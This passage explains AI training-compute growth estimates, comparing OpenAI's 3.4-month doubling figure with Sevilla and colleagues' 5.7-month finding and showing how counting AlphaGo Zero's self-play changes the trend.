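With self-play included, OpenAI's headline growth figure holds to within about a factor of two, which is the accuracy OpenAI claimed for its estimates. The operation count is higher than Carey's figure, but it assumes 1,600 new forward passes per move, which is an upper limit. Counting only training updates, compute grew about 1,400-fold, based on Epoch AI's figures for both systems.

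Counting self-play also makes growth look much faster. The two systems are about five years apart, so the 300,000-fold increase with self-play means a doubling every 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's published 3.4. Without self-play, the increase is 1,400-fold, which means a doubling every 5.8 months.

Without AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's appendix is Google's 2016 translation network, at about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 14,000 times AlexNet's compute four years earlier, which still gives a doubling every 3.5 months. But OpenAI had multiplied its hardware estimate by about 32 to allow for the larger dataset behind Google's production version. This multiplier was a guess, the geometric midpoint of 10 and 100, and without it the doubling time would be 5.5 months. The speed of the 2018 trend depended on a few very large systems whose totals were also the hardest to estimate.

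### How fast training compute grew

Sevilla and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. That is growth of about 4.3-fold a year, compared with about 11.5-fold for OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months. They considered three possible reasons for the difference: they had more systems, they covered a longer period, and they separated unusually large models from the rest. They concluded that either the longer period or the separation was enough to explain it.

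Their main evidence is a fit to the years that OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero.

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 |
| | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 |
| | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 |
| | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 |

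For the period OpenAI studied, the two analyses nearly agree. The 3.7-month estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, so the data for those years are also consistent with the slower rate.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and OpenAI's fit combined them with the other models. They prefer the second reading, partly because they think a sharp change in funding explains the large models, but they say they are not confident in the distinction.

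In the table, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either half. This is partly because the fitted line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the second half starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This 20-fold drop probably reflects which systems entered the sample rather than a sudden fall in the compute used for typical training runs.

They also dropped five systems whose compute was far below that of others from the same years, often from newer areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They kept the very large systems in the main analysis, but in a separate analysis of record-setting models they tried leaving out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master. According to their table, this shortened the doubling time for 2016 to 2022 from 8.5 to 7.5 months, although their text gives the 8.5-month figure as a year. It also raised the share of variation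 explained by a straight-line fit from 66 to 93 per cent.

AlphaGo Zero can make the trend steeper or flatter, depending on where it falls in the period. It came near the end of OpenAI's data, so its very high total made the line steeper. In a period that starts in 2016, it comes near the beginning, and the same total makes later growth look slow. Under Epoch AI's current figure, which counts only the updates, it would not have set a record, because Google's translation network had already used about ten times as much compute.

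The same choice affects whether growth seemed to stall after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. On Epoch AI's current figures, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much. To allow for errors in their estimates, Sevilla and colleagues randomly multiplied each one by a number between a half and two. That range is reasonable for ordinary counting mistakes, but it is far too narrow to cover a change of convention that moves one system's estimate by a factor of 500.

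Later evidence supports the slower rate. Carey argued in 2018 that the fast trend would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years, and calculated that if it lasted until about early 2022, the largest run would use roughly 1.3 × 10⁷ petaflop/s-days, or 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Google's PaLM language model, published in April 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 450 times less. In their online summary, Sevilla and colleagues note that Epoch AI has since estimated that training compute for leading models grows four to five times a year, doubling every five to six months.

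None of these rates describes game-playing systems well. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train vision systems grew fairly steadily, doubling every 6.0 months across 25 systems. For 13 game-playing systems, the best-fit doubling time was 4.5 months, but the interval was wide enough to include a decline in compute. They suggest that the sample was too small, that different games may scale differently, or that researchers had not advanced game-playing systems as systematically as vision and language systems. Inconsistent counting of self-play could add to the scatter, since it affects estimates for game-playing systems much more than those for image classifiers.
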